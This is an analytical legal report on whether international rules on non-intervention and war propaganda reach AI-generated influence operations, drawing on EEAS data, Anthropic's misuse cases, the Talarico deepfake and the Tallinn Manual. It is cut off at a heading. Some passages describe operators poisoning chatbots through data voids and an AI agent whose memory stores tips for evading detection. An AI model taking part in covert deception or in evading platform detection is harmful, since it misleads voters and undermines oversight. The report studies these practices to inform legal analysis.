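# Whether International Law on Propaganda and Non-Intervention Reaches AI-Generated Influence Operations

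## How AI influence operations work and which legal rules might apply

An influence operation is an organised effort, usually covert, to change what a foreign public believes or does. Governments ran them long before the internet, using planted newspaper stories, front organisations and radio stations with hidden owners. In the past few years, AI systems have started to write and translate the posts, make the pictures and videos and, in more elaborate operations, run the fake accounts that spread them.

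Several rules of international law might apply. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its choice of government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 (ICCPR) requires its parties to prohibit propaganda for war. The law of armed conflict permits some ways of deceiving an enemy and forbids others. None of these rules mentions AI, and lawyers disagree about how much political lying they cover, whether people or AI produce it.

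European officials call this activity foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The European External Action Service, the European Union's diplomatic service, tracks it. Its fourth report on the subject (EEAS, 2026) defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Calling something FIMI therefore leaves open whether it broke any law. The member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, have no uniform understanding of the term, according to the Council's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026).

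EEAS analysts recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and found that 147 of them (27%) used AI, up from 41 a year earlier. The 2025 incidents ran through some 10,500 channels, from social media accounts to invented news sites, and targeted more than a hundred countries, most often Ukraine (112 incidents), France (107) and Moldova (94). These figures cover only what EEAS detected, and it does not monitor every region or language. Of the material it logged, 88% was on X, partly because X's data is easier to access than that of other platforms. Still, better detection alone probably does not explain the rise from 41 to 147. EEAS tied 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. The remaining 65% are more awkward for a lawyer, because EEAS could not attribute them, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

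### What AI does at each step

The early steps of an influence operation are normally hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how customers abused the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, gives an unusual view of these steps because people used the models while they were still building their operations.

Influence operations now use AI for planning that used to take a staffed office. Operators working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude draft doctrine manuals, a system of fake personas, timing schemes for amplifying posts and a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects on official letterhead. Operations also analyse data to choose their audiences. One commercial platform aimed at Malaysia took in census data and millions of voter records, then sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies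 by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Another operation, aimed at Iranians, scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped the people it found by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

The volume of these operations comes from AI-written text. A French advertising agency's software prompted Claude for articles in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links each, and published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. Sometimes it had the model rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different readers. Translation adds almost no cost. EEAS analysts describe texts that follow near-identical templates across languages, and the Iranian operators, who already worked in six languages, planned to expand to 20.

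Operators use other tools for sound and pictures. The EEAS calls synthetic audio a standard technique and reports that operators have moved from generic AI voices to cloning the voices of particular people. Such realistic fakes of real people or events are called deepfakes. Claude does not generate images, so a one-person operation in Bangladesh had it write 1,500 image prompts, which the operator probably fed to another company's model. When an operation uses several AI suppliers in this way, each one sees only part of it.

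Operators must then run the accounts. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand of them on X. Its software "warmed up" each one with ordinary-looking behaviour before use, and renewed the account's cookies and internet addresses. The operation aimed at Iranians went further and used an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The agent's memory files held banned words, approved sources and tips for evading detection, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. A later section considers whether such persistence, or the persuasive power of AI swarms that researchers have begun to measure, changes the legal result.

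Observers differ on where AI influence operations are heading. In 2025, the EEAS saw a steady stream of mostly poor material meant to be present everywhere. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, summarising research by the company Two Six Technologies, describes the reverse on X, where fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, used more images and went quiet for long stretches each day, as a sleeping person would. Both may be right, since Two Six followed long-lived accounts on one platform and left out throwaway ones. Both report weak results, and the typical account in the Two Six data drew one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts.

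The newest step is getting chatbots to repeat planted claims. People now ask AI systems questions or read the AI summaries above their search results, and these tools search the open web for answers. If the only pages on a subject come from a propaganda network, the answer may repeat their claims. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void.

How often chatbots repeat foreign propaganda depends on the subject. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test in which the broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, put 30 questions built on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six popular chatbots. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results, while AI search summaries did worse than both. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all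 15 stories, so the chatbots could probably find rebuttals. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, instead tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. Chatbots are therefore most vulnerable on obscure subjects and on stories too new to have been fact-checked.

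### The Talarico video

The second kind of gap appeared in Texas in October 2026, when James Talarico, a Democrat and former teacher, was running for the US Senate against the Republican Ken Paxton. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account posted video of a man who gave the name of one of Talarico's former pupils and accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012.

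The pupil exists, and Talarico did teach at that school, but the accusation was invented. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the real man, reached by phone the next day, said he was not the person in the video and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never harmed him. He thought someone had taken his pictures and posts from Facebook. A detection tool rated the two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-made, and the speaker's lips did not fully match the sound. Such tools make mistakes, so the real man's denial is stronger evidence than the scores.

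According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of close to a million views for the deepfakes. Both figures measure exposure, not how many viewers lived in Texas or believed what they saw.

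Almost 24 hours after the post, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that the claim carried more authority as a chatbot's answer than it would have as a post. She adds that the video's makers may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

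Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, their name for a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, gives some of the evidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had earlier shared Storm-1516's. The group had also made nearly the same accusation in 2024 against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz. A second video that month, a fake newscast, misused the name and picture of a former intern of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. This is good evidence of a common source, but it does not show which Russian office, if any, gave an order. The Russian embassy, which has denied election interference in the past, did not immediately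 respond to questions, and neither did the US cybersecurity agency that had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections.

American officials use terms that can mislead a reader of international law. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, reported that two senior Democrats who had received a classified intelligence assessment that week described a robust "influence" environment but no sign of "interference", by which they meant hacking election systems or tampering with votes. In international law, the line between lawful influence and unlawful intervention lies elsewhere, and its location is the main point in dispute.

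### Nine operations in Anthropic's files

People learned of the Talarico video because it spread, whereas Anthropic's nine cases were discovered where the material was produced. In most of those cases, few real people read the material. Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six.

| Main audience | Who ran it, on Anthropic's evidence | Reach |
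|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator for Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group and its successor | 4 |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa, English speakers | Four people supplying the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | No rating |
| Iranians and foreign publics | Staff in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions | 3 |
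| UN bodies and the debate on Sudan | One operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | 3 |
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company selling the service | 2 |
| United States, Brazil, France, DR Congo and others | LKM Company, a French advertising agency with unknown clients | 2 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People working for media of the MEK, an exiled opposition movement | 2 |
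| Rural Bangladesh | One person promoting the Awami League, a party out of power | 3 |
| Kenya | One local marketer | 1 |

The operation with the widest reach used the oldest medium, radio. In Bangui, capital of the Central African Republic, its Russian-speaking coordinator used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into daily scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner group founded and funded. The coordinator also had Claude write staff contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored journalists' articles against political criteria, and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. The coordinator asked for text naming real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the coordinator switched to anonymous sourcing.

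In the Russian state-media case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A chain of outlets then repeated the same story until it looked independently reported. The material included invented, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. In one of these operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats. One matched Telegram post had about 2,000 views.

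The Emirati operator aimed at institutions more than at the public. In a doctrine file used across hundreds of sessions, it instructed the model to work for the dismantling of the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator also built about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It ghost-wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. Anthropic has high confidence in the link to Emirati officials but could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

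Anthropic's account calls for some caution because the company picked its most notable cases, cannot follow an operation once the material leaves its platform, and has an interest in showing that it catches abusers. Outsiders corroborate parts of the account. The Bangui investigation, for example, began with a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a research project. Anthropic also counts purely domestic campaigns as influence operations, so the table includes Kenya and Bangladesh although neither case involves a known foreign sponsor.

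Anthropic ties four of the nine operations to a state (middle column). It traces the other five to companies, an exile movement and private individuals, sometimes with an unidentified paying client.

### Treaties, custom and expert manuals

That column matters because international law chiefly binds states. It does so through two main kinds of rule.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it, so each state's position needs checking. The United States, for example, signed but never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains much of the modern law on deceiving an enemy, so the protocol does not bind it as a treaty. A state can also join with a reservation that excludes or narrows a clause.

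Customary international law binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law. Heads of state send each other condolences, for example, but this is not a customary rule because nobody thinks the law requires it. Non-intervention is a customary rule, so it binds all states, including Russia and the United States.

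Customary international law is hard to establish for covert conduct. Many states run influence operations, but this is weak evidence that the operations are lawful, because a government that runs fake accounts and denies doing so is not claiming a right to run them. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, reasoned similarly in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, holding that when a state breaks a rule and defends itself by pleading an exception, its conduct tends to confirm the rule. It is also hard to show that custom prohibits influence operations. Governments targeted by them usually call them hostile or unacceptable but seldom say which rule of international law the sender broke, which leaves little evidence that they regard the conduct as unlawful.

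Experts have written manuals to help fill this gap. The best known in this area is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, which independent experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It sets out 154 rules, with commentary that records where the experts disagreed. The manual does not bind states, but the statute of the International Court of Justice lets judges use the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary aid in finding the law, and government lawyers do cite the manual, sometimes to disagree with it. The manual predates tools that can generate convincing video from a sentence of text.

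Companies and individuals mostly answer to national law, though a person can be guilty of a war crime and armed groups must obey some of the rules of war. The rule of non-intervention does not itself bind the French agency or the Istanbul software firm. It comes into play only if their conduct counts in law as that of a state, a test the report takes up under legal responsibility. Under their own terms of use, X suspended the Talarico account and Anthropic closed the accounts it found, without needing international law.

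### An invented operation in four stages

Real cases are poorly suited to testing legal rules because too many facts are missing, so later sections apply the law to a hypothetical case. State A runs 10,000 AI-operated personas against State B. This number is realistic, since Two Six Technologies counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts on X for each of the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks.

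1. For eighteen months the personas post divisive messages about State B's politics. Most of it is opinion of a kind that real citizens of State B also voice. The main lie concerns who is speaking.
2. In election week the system sends 200,000 chosen voters a fabricated video of a candidate and a false date for the vote.
3. Some time later the personas urge the people of State B to support an invasion of their country by State A.
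4. State A invades. During the war the system sends State B's soldiers a fake order to surrender, and sends civilians a fake evacuation route.

The stages differ in ways that tend to matter legally. In the first, a reader who knew who wrote the message would discount it but might find nothing in it to correct. The second contains two lies, one about a person and one about how to vote. A voter who believes the false date may arrive after the polls have closed without having changed their mind about anything. In the third, the content may be sincere advocacy with no false statement of fact. By the fourth, the two states are at war, so the law of armed conflict governs much of what they do to each other, and the soldiers and civilians who receive the messages have different status under it.

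For simplicity, the example assumes that State A's own intelligence service runs the system, so responsibility is not in dispute at first. It also assumes that the service's officers set the goals for each stage, while AI agents choose the wording, timing and individual recipients.

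## The view that influence is lawful unless it coerces

On the strict reading of non-intervention, State A's officers do not breach the rule by running their 10,000 personas for eighteen months. A state breaches non-intervention only when it coerces another state, and on this view coercion means forcing a choice. Someone who reads a post and changes their mind has still made a choice, even if the post was a lie written by a machine. Most of the lawyers who first examined Russia's operation in the 2016 US election reached a similar result because they found no coercion.

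### The two conditions in Nicaragua v. United States

The modern test for prohibited intervention comes from a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and for laying mines in Nicaraguan ports. The Court ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour. It held that a prohibited intervention must bear on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy, and must use "methods of coercion" against that freedom of choice. Lawyers call these matters the reserved domain. The Court described coercion as the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

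Elections fall within a state's reserved domain unless it has accepted a binding obligation about them. The Court found nothing to stop a state from committing itself by treaty to hold free elections, and other parties to the treaty could then complain if it did not. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of breaking such a commitment, but the Court found only a political pledge with no legal force. Few governments have made binding promises about how they choose their leaders, so arguments about election propaganda are nearly always about whether it was coercive.

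The Court did not define coercion. It gave the use of force, either direct or through support for armed groups, as a particularly obvious example, and said it would define only the aspects of the rule relevant to the dispute. The judges were not deciding whether a planted newspaper story could be intervention. Lawyers who cite the judgment to show that propaganda is lawful are therefore drawing an inference, though a reasonable one.

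Another part of the Nicaragua judgment supports this view. The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, in 1985, banned trade with it. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule on intervention. Supporters argue that if a superpower's trade embargo does not breach the rule, a network of fake accounts can hardly do so. The comparison is weaker than it looks because no state claims a right to pose as another country's voters, whereas the Court noted that a state may normally stop trading with another when it likes.

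The Court relied partly on UN General Assembly declarations to show that non-intervention binds all states. These are not treaties, so it matters how governments treated them. In 1965 the United States voted for a declaration against intervention but called it a statement of political intention and not of law. In 1970 the Assembly adopted the Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations, which repeated the essentials of the earlier text, and the United States made no such statement about it. The Court took this as evidence that the United States accepted the principle as law.

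Both sides can quote the Friendly Relations Declaration. The Declaration condemns armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state's personality or its political, economic and cultural elements, which sounds broad enough to cover a covert propaganda campaign. It also forbids political, economic or other measures to coerce a state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Strict readers stress the word "coerce" and point out that the International Court of Justice knew the whole text when it made coercion the test. They can add that the Declaration addresses propaganda in its section on the use of force, rather than the one on non-intervention, and there requires states to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression.

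### Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual

The fullest statement of the strict reading is in the commentary to Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0. The rule forbids a state to intervene, including by cyber means, in another's internal or external affairs. The manual was written by nineteen authors and sponsored by CCDCOE, a centre in Estonia (CCDCOE, *Tallinn Manual*). According to the commentary, persuasion, criticism, public diplomacy, propaganda, retribution and "mere maliciousness" are not coercion, because they merely influence the target state's voluntary actions (quoted in White 2025, *The Silent Treatment*).

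Under the experts' test, a coercive act must have "the potential for compelling" the target state to do something it would otherwise not do, or to refrain from something it would otherwise do. The act needs only the potential to compel, so a threat can be coercive even if the target resists it. If State A disables a gas pipeline to make State B give way in negotiations over an energy treaty, that is coercion even if State B refuses, because State A has made refusal seriously harmful. If State A instead pays for articles saying that the treaty is good for State B, it imposes no penalty for refusal, and State B's ministers and voters can read the articles and still reject the treaty.

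Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, traces the philosophical idea behind this view through Robert Nozick's account of coercive threats. The standard example is a gunman who demands your money or your life. You still decide, but the gunman has left you only one acceptable choice. Wheatley explains this account to argue for a wider one.

The Tallinn experts disagreed about how far coercion extends. The majority thought a state must design its coercive effort to influence outcomes or conduct in a reserved matter. A few thought it enough that an act deprives the target state of control over the matter, even if no one is trying to change the state's behaviour. The experts also disagreed about what causal link the rule requires between the coercive act and its effect. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online guide to cyber law, treats the majority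 and minority views as the two main approaches to coercion. Its 2022 version adds that mere persuasion or propaganda is insufficient under both. The disagreement therefore matters less for ordinary propaganda than for lies that stop people from acting on a decision they have already made.

Covert operations are a problem for the strict reading. In Wheatley's best example, a foreign state hacks into the election commission's computers and changes the vote totals, and the commission unknowingly declares the wrong winner. Nobody has threatened the commission or bent its will. Under the gunman model, even such blatant interference would not be coercive, a conclusion hardly any government accepts.

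A strict reader can answer that State B installed the losing candidate, which it would not otherwise have done, and that this satisfies the Tallinn test. I think this answer works, but it gives up the requirement that the victim know about the pressure. Strict readers then need another reason to treat a deceived voter differently from a deceived official. Their best reason is that a hacker replaces the voters' decision, while a propagandist supplies misleading material for a decision that voters still make. The next section covers lawyers who find this distinction too weak.

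A new edition could settle some of this. CCDCOE launched the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project in 2021 as a five-year revision and invited outside experts to suggest changes that reflect newer state practice. The new edition had not appeared by late October 2026, when Just Security's author page for Marko Milanovic, one of the manual's general editors, still described the project as ongoing. Without new text on influence, governments and scholars still debate the 2017 commentary.

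### What governments have written

Since about 2016, governments have published papers on how they think international law applies to cyber operations. In one respect these carry more weight than the manual, because states, not professors, make customary law. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 37 states that have published such papers, about a fifth of the UN's members. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports research by Kubo Mačák, a law professor at Exeter, who found that most of the 37 are in the global north. Mačák regards the papers as more than policy statements because they contain legal reasoning, but their exact legal weight remains uncertain.

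The following positions come nearest to the strict reading. All of them are about cyber operations in general, and none deals with AI.

| State | What coercion involves | What the government wrote about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (2022) | Depriving a state of free choice, compelling it or imposing an outcome | Public diplomacy, criticism, persuasion and propaganda are not coercion |
| Denmark | A potential for compelling the state to act as it otherwise would not | Persuasion, criticism and public diplomacy are not enough |
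| Netherlands (2019) | Compelling a course of action the state would not choose | Non-intervention sets limits on activity such as swaying elections through social media |
| Norway (2021) | Compelling a course of action the state would not choose | Merely influential or persuasive activity is not illegal intervention |
| Switzerland (2021) | Seeking to make a state act, or refrain, against its own choice | Exerting influence is permissible; the line depends on the case |
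| Germany (2021) | Manifestly bending the state's will | Sharp criticism and persistent attempts to persuade are not coercion as such |
| United States (2021) | No definition, but a "relatively narrow" rule | Interfering with the ability to hold an election, or manipulating its results, is a clear violation |

Canada's position is the strongest textual support for the strict reading. Its government adopted a fairly broad definition of coercion, which includes depriving a state of its freedom of choice, and still excluded propaganda, so the exclusion does not depend on a belief that only threats can coerce. Canada did not say whether "propaganda" covers a covert campaign of fabricated evidence as well as a slanted broadcast under a government's own name.

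Other governments support this view less than they first appear to. Denmark follows the Tallinn wording closely, but its list of persuasion, criticism and public diplomacy leaves out propaganda. The Dutch paper, reproduced on the UN research institute's Cyber Policy Portal, defines coercion as compulsion, which is central to the strict reading. But it does not exempt propaganda, and the Dutch government warned that the definition had "not yet fully crystallised in international law". It also used attempts to influence elections through social media as its example of conduct on which the rule sets boundaries.

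Norway departs from the strict reading on truthful material obtained by hacking. Its government wrote that persuasion is lawful, but that a state would break the rule by hacking confidential information and leaking it to sway public opinion, if it intended to alter an election result. Germany accepted that online disinformation could be unlawful if a state deliberately used it to incite riots or civil strife that seriously impeded voting. German officials compared such a campaign to support for insurgents, so their example is close to the kind of coercion the Court considered in 1986.

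Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, found that only Canada and Finland ruled out coercion by disinformation. Benincasa put the United States, Italy and the Netherlands in the middle and read Germany, Poland, New Zealand and Britain as accepting that some disinformation operations could be coercive. If that count is right, governments widely support the rule that influence is unlawful only if it coerces, but far fewer have endorsed the claim that disinformation can never coerce.

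### Why a high threshold appeals to lawyers

Even if the texts were clearer, there would be practical reasons to keep the threshold high. Iran's armed forces took the broadest position in CCDCOE's collection, declaring in 2020 that "engineering the public opinions" on the eve of an election could be gross intervention, as could sending mass messages to voters to affect the result. A government that controls its own media could use such a rule against a foreign broadcaster that reports ballot-stuffing, or against an exile group with foreign funding. Strict readers would rather tolerate some foreign lying than give that government a legal claim.

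A low threshold would also make retaliation easier. A state injured by a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop. If fake accounts were enough to count as intervention, every state that found some could claim this right, often on evidence it would not publish. Judges would also have to separate truth from exaggeration and invention in propaganda, which they can mostly avoid under the coercion test.

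These arguments are strongest against a general ban on propaganda. They are much weaker against a rule that covers only covert deception about who is speaking or about how to vote, since such a rule would not restrict a foreign broadcaster that signs its reports. The danger of abuse is a reason to word a prohibition narrowly, but it does not prove that existing law contains none.

### What governments have done and left unsaid

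Strict readers also appeal to history. *Does Foreign Electoral Interference Violate International Law?* says the United States and the Soviet Union "almost routinely meddled" in foreign elections during the Cold War. Smaller powers now meddle too. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn 2.0 project, writes in *Foreign cyber interference in elections* that during the 2020 US election Russia ran influence operations for Donald Trump, Iran ran a covert campaign against him, and Cuba and Venezuela also tried to affect the outcome. He notes that Russia did not attempt to alter any technical part of the voting.

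The reaction to Russia's 2016 operation is the best test of this view, because the United States was powerful, publicly identified Russia as responsible and had the legal terms to make an accusation. Two days after the vote, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in a speech that a state that manipulated another country's election results would clearly violate the rule of non-intervention. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had used hacking and propaganda to help Trump and to undermine faith in the democratic process. Yet the US government did not accuse Russia of breaching non-intervention. It expelled 35 Russian officials, imposed sanctions and later brought criminal charges against Russians under American law.

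Russian operatives stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, and WikiLeaks published them. Ohlin (2017), in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, called this corrosive to democracy but found it unclear whether it was coercive. The answer depended on whether one defined coercion narrowly or broadly, and Ohlin found little in international law to decide between the two.

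Later cases follow the same pattern. EU Cyber Direct's *Creating consequences for election interference*, written around 2020, observed that states had refrained from invoking international law over election interference, even though some governments thought they could. Benincasa wrote in September 2023 that states had never directly alleged violations of international law over disinformation. Britain came close in October 2018, when it accused Russian military intelligence of flagrantly violating international law, but that complaint concerned cyberattacks and named no particular rule. It is less certain whether any government has named non-intervention since 2023 when publicly blaming another state for propaganda.

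Silence matters because custom depends on what states accept as law, and a state can show acceptance by failing to object. In 1986 the Court looked for evidence of legal belief both in the states that act and in "other States in a position to react". The International Law Commission, a UN body that helps codify international law, concluded in 2018 that failure to react over time may be evidence of acceptance if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Strict readers think the years since 2016 meet those conditions, because rich democracies knew about the operations, were angry about them and still did not call them intervention.

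I do not think the silence proves that much. Many victims never learn who targeted them, and EEAS could not attribute most of the incidents it recorded. A state that does know may have learned it from an intelligence source it cannot reveal. It may run operations of its own and prefer not to announce a rule that would bind it. It also may not need the legal claim, since it can expel diplomats without alleging a breach and prosecute hackers under its own statutes. Only countermeasures require it to show that the other state broke international law, and few governments have wanted to take them in response to propaganda.

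A government's silence about whether influence operations are lawful can conceal doubt. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that states had no consensus on the precise scope of non-intervention, and that his department's lawyers must therefore "tread carefully" when they examine a proposed cyber operation. A government confident that it had a right to run covert influence operations would have less reason for care.

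The Nicaragua judgment can be used both for and against this view. The Court considered many recent cases of foreign support for opposition movements and found that they had created no right to intervene, because the states involved had claimed none. But it added that it could not attribute to states legal views they had not put forward. A court therefore cannot treat victim states' diplomatic complaints as legal objections when those states chose not to make any.

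When the evidence is inconclusive, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Strict readers can invoke the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the predecessor of today's International Court held that one cannot presume restrictions on the independence of states. On that basis, whoever says the law forbids lying to foreign voters must prove it. Their opponents reply that they are proposing no new restriction, because non-intervention already binds every state. In their view, asking what "coercion" covers is ordinary interpretation, which does not require a fresh round of protests for each new method. I find this reply persuasive for conduct that resembles accepted examples of coercion, such as shutting down a vote, but less so for familiar kinds of political lies, which governments have had a century or more to condemn as intervention.

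### The fabricated video and the false voting date

In the second stage of the invented operation, State A sends 200,000 voters a fabricated video of a candidate and a false date for the election. The strict reading treats these two messages differently, even though both are lies, both concern the reserved domain and the same system delivers them.

The video is almost certainly not intervention on this view. Even if it is vicious and effective, it works by changing what voters think of a candidate. They can still vote for whomever they like, officials count the votes accurately, and State B seats the winner. The Talarico video was of this type. Strict readers would change their answer only if the video had physical consequences. *Disinformation as an instrument of foreign intervention into electoral process*, from the Ukrainian legal think tank CEDEM, argues that disinformation can be unlawful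 intervention only where it leads to consequences of this kind, such as unrest or violent rallies. Germany's example of riots that impede voting would also fit.

Even if the video does not breach the rule of non-intervention, it may break other laws. State B can prosecute anyone within its reach who broke its election or defamation laws. Schmitt's *"Virtual" Disenfranchisement* lists two other international rules that election meddling might breach: respect for sovereignty and a state's duty to take care that others do not launch harmful operations from its territory. The duty of care is irrelevant when State A runs the system itself. The sovereignty rule may not help State B much either, since CEDEM reports that the Tallinn experts regarded propaganda as compatible with sovereignty.

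The false date is a harder case for strict readers, because it keeps people from voting without persuading them of anything about the candidates. Governments have described comparable results as intervention when enough voters are excluded. Canada's example is a hack that disables an election commission days before a vote and prevents a significant number of citizens from voting, and New Zealand's is an operation that deprives "a significant part of the electorate" of the ability to vote.

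One strict reader might still call the false date lawful. The polling stations are open, the commission's computers work and State A has not made State B's government do anything. On this argument, the voters are private people, and fooling them does not compel their state. Another would answer that in an election the state makes its choice through its voters, so a foreign power that keeps enough of them away has compelled a different choice. The second answer seems better to me, since otherwise a strict reader would struggle to explain why the Canadian hack is unlawful. That hack does not threaten anyone either, and it matters mainly because citizens cannot vote.

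Even so, 200,000 messages may not be enough. If one recipient in ten believed the false date, 20,000 people would lose their vote. That could decide a close constituency but would make little difference to most national totals. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, governments have not agreed that election interference is illegal when it neither alters the vote count nor prevents the orderly conduct of the election. A false date that reached a few thousand people would probably fall in that disputed area, while one that emptied polling stations across a region would not.

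State B would also find the false date easier to prove than the video. The intention to keep people from voting is plain from a message that gives them the wrong day. Many countries also record who voted, so if State B could identify the recipients, it could compare their turnout with that of similar voters who received nothing. It could not make the same comparison of how people voted after seeing the video, because the ballot is secret.

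## The view that covert deception can already break the law

The secret vote hack is a hard case for the strict reading because it involves no threat. Lawyers who take the wider reading call it coercion because it takes away a state's control over its own election, and they argue that a covert lie can sometimes do the same.

Some of these lawyers also rely on rules that don't require coercion, mainly respect for sovereignty and the right of peoples to self-determination. Few want to outlaw all propaganda. They object when a state hides who is speaking, or invents facts, to corrupt a decision that belongs to another country.

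### Coercion without a threat

Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, distinguishes two kinds of coercion. One is extortion, in which a state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other state refuses. The harm need not be related to the demand. In 2017, Saudi Arabia and its allies cut flights and trade with Qatar to make it change its policies. Extortion of this kind affects the calculations of a country's leaders, who can still refuse, as Qatar's did.

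The other kind of coercion is control, in which a state acts directly on another's affairs and leaves it unable to carry out its own choices, with or without a demand. Milanovic compares this to police arresting someone or seizing money from their bank account. The officers coerce the person even if they make no threat. The hacked vote count is coercive in the same way, and the extortion model cannot explain it.

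Lawyers accepted some cases of control as intervention long before elections were hacked. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua merely by funding the contras, and it did not ask whether the money came with a demand on Nicaragua's government. Lawyers also generally treat premature recognition of a breakaway region as intervention. Several governments, including Australia, New Zealand and Britain, now define coercion partly in terms of control. Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that disruptive cyber conduct might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific act that it had forced on the victim or prevented.

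Milanovic also rejects the idea that a state must know it is being coerced. A vote hack works best if nobody notices, because a government that found out would annul the election. A knowledge requirement would therefore excuse the most successful attacks. The same reasoning applies to a fake persona, which loses much of its influence once readers learn who runs it.

The non-intervention rule is harder to apply to disinformation than to hacking. Milanovic considers election operations ranging from attacks on voting machines to disinformation that smears a candidate or suppresses votes, and he accepts that governments do not agree that all of them are coercive. Disinformation is a hard case for him because it can seriously damage a political system, but its effect is difficult to measure. Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood, whom he cites, wrote in 2009 that a foreign broadcast probably breaches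 the rule if it is "deliberately false and intended to produce dissent or encourage insurgents". Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, went further and treated disinformation campaigns as coercion if a state intends them to manipulate the population's views. This test would cover much of the propaganda that states have always produced.

A strict reader could use Milanovic's own words against this extension. He writes that control "does not lie on the same spectrum as influence", and a lie seems to be influence rather than control. Voters who believe a lie still fill in their own ballots, and State B still counts those ballots. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, raised a wider objection in 2023. She warned that if loss of control were enough, any disruptive cyber activity could become intervention, even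 if it affected another state unwittingly.

Milanovic answers the wider objection by limiting the rule to intended and severe losses of control. Hacking one voting machine would not be enough, but changing the tallies in key areas would. These limits deal with Krass's worry, but they do not show that a deceived voter has lost control rather than used it badly. The control model therefore explains vote hacking and the funding of rebels well, but applying it to disinformation requires a further argument about what deception does to a choice.

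### Fraud as a substitute for force

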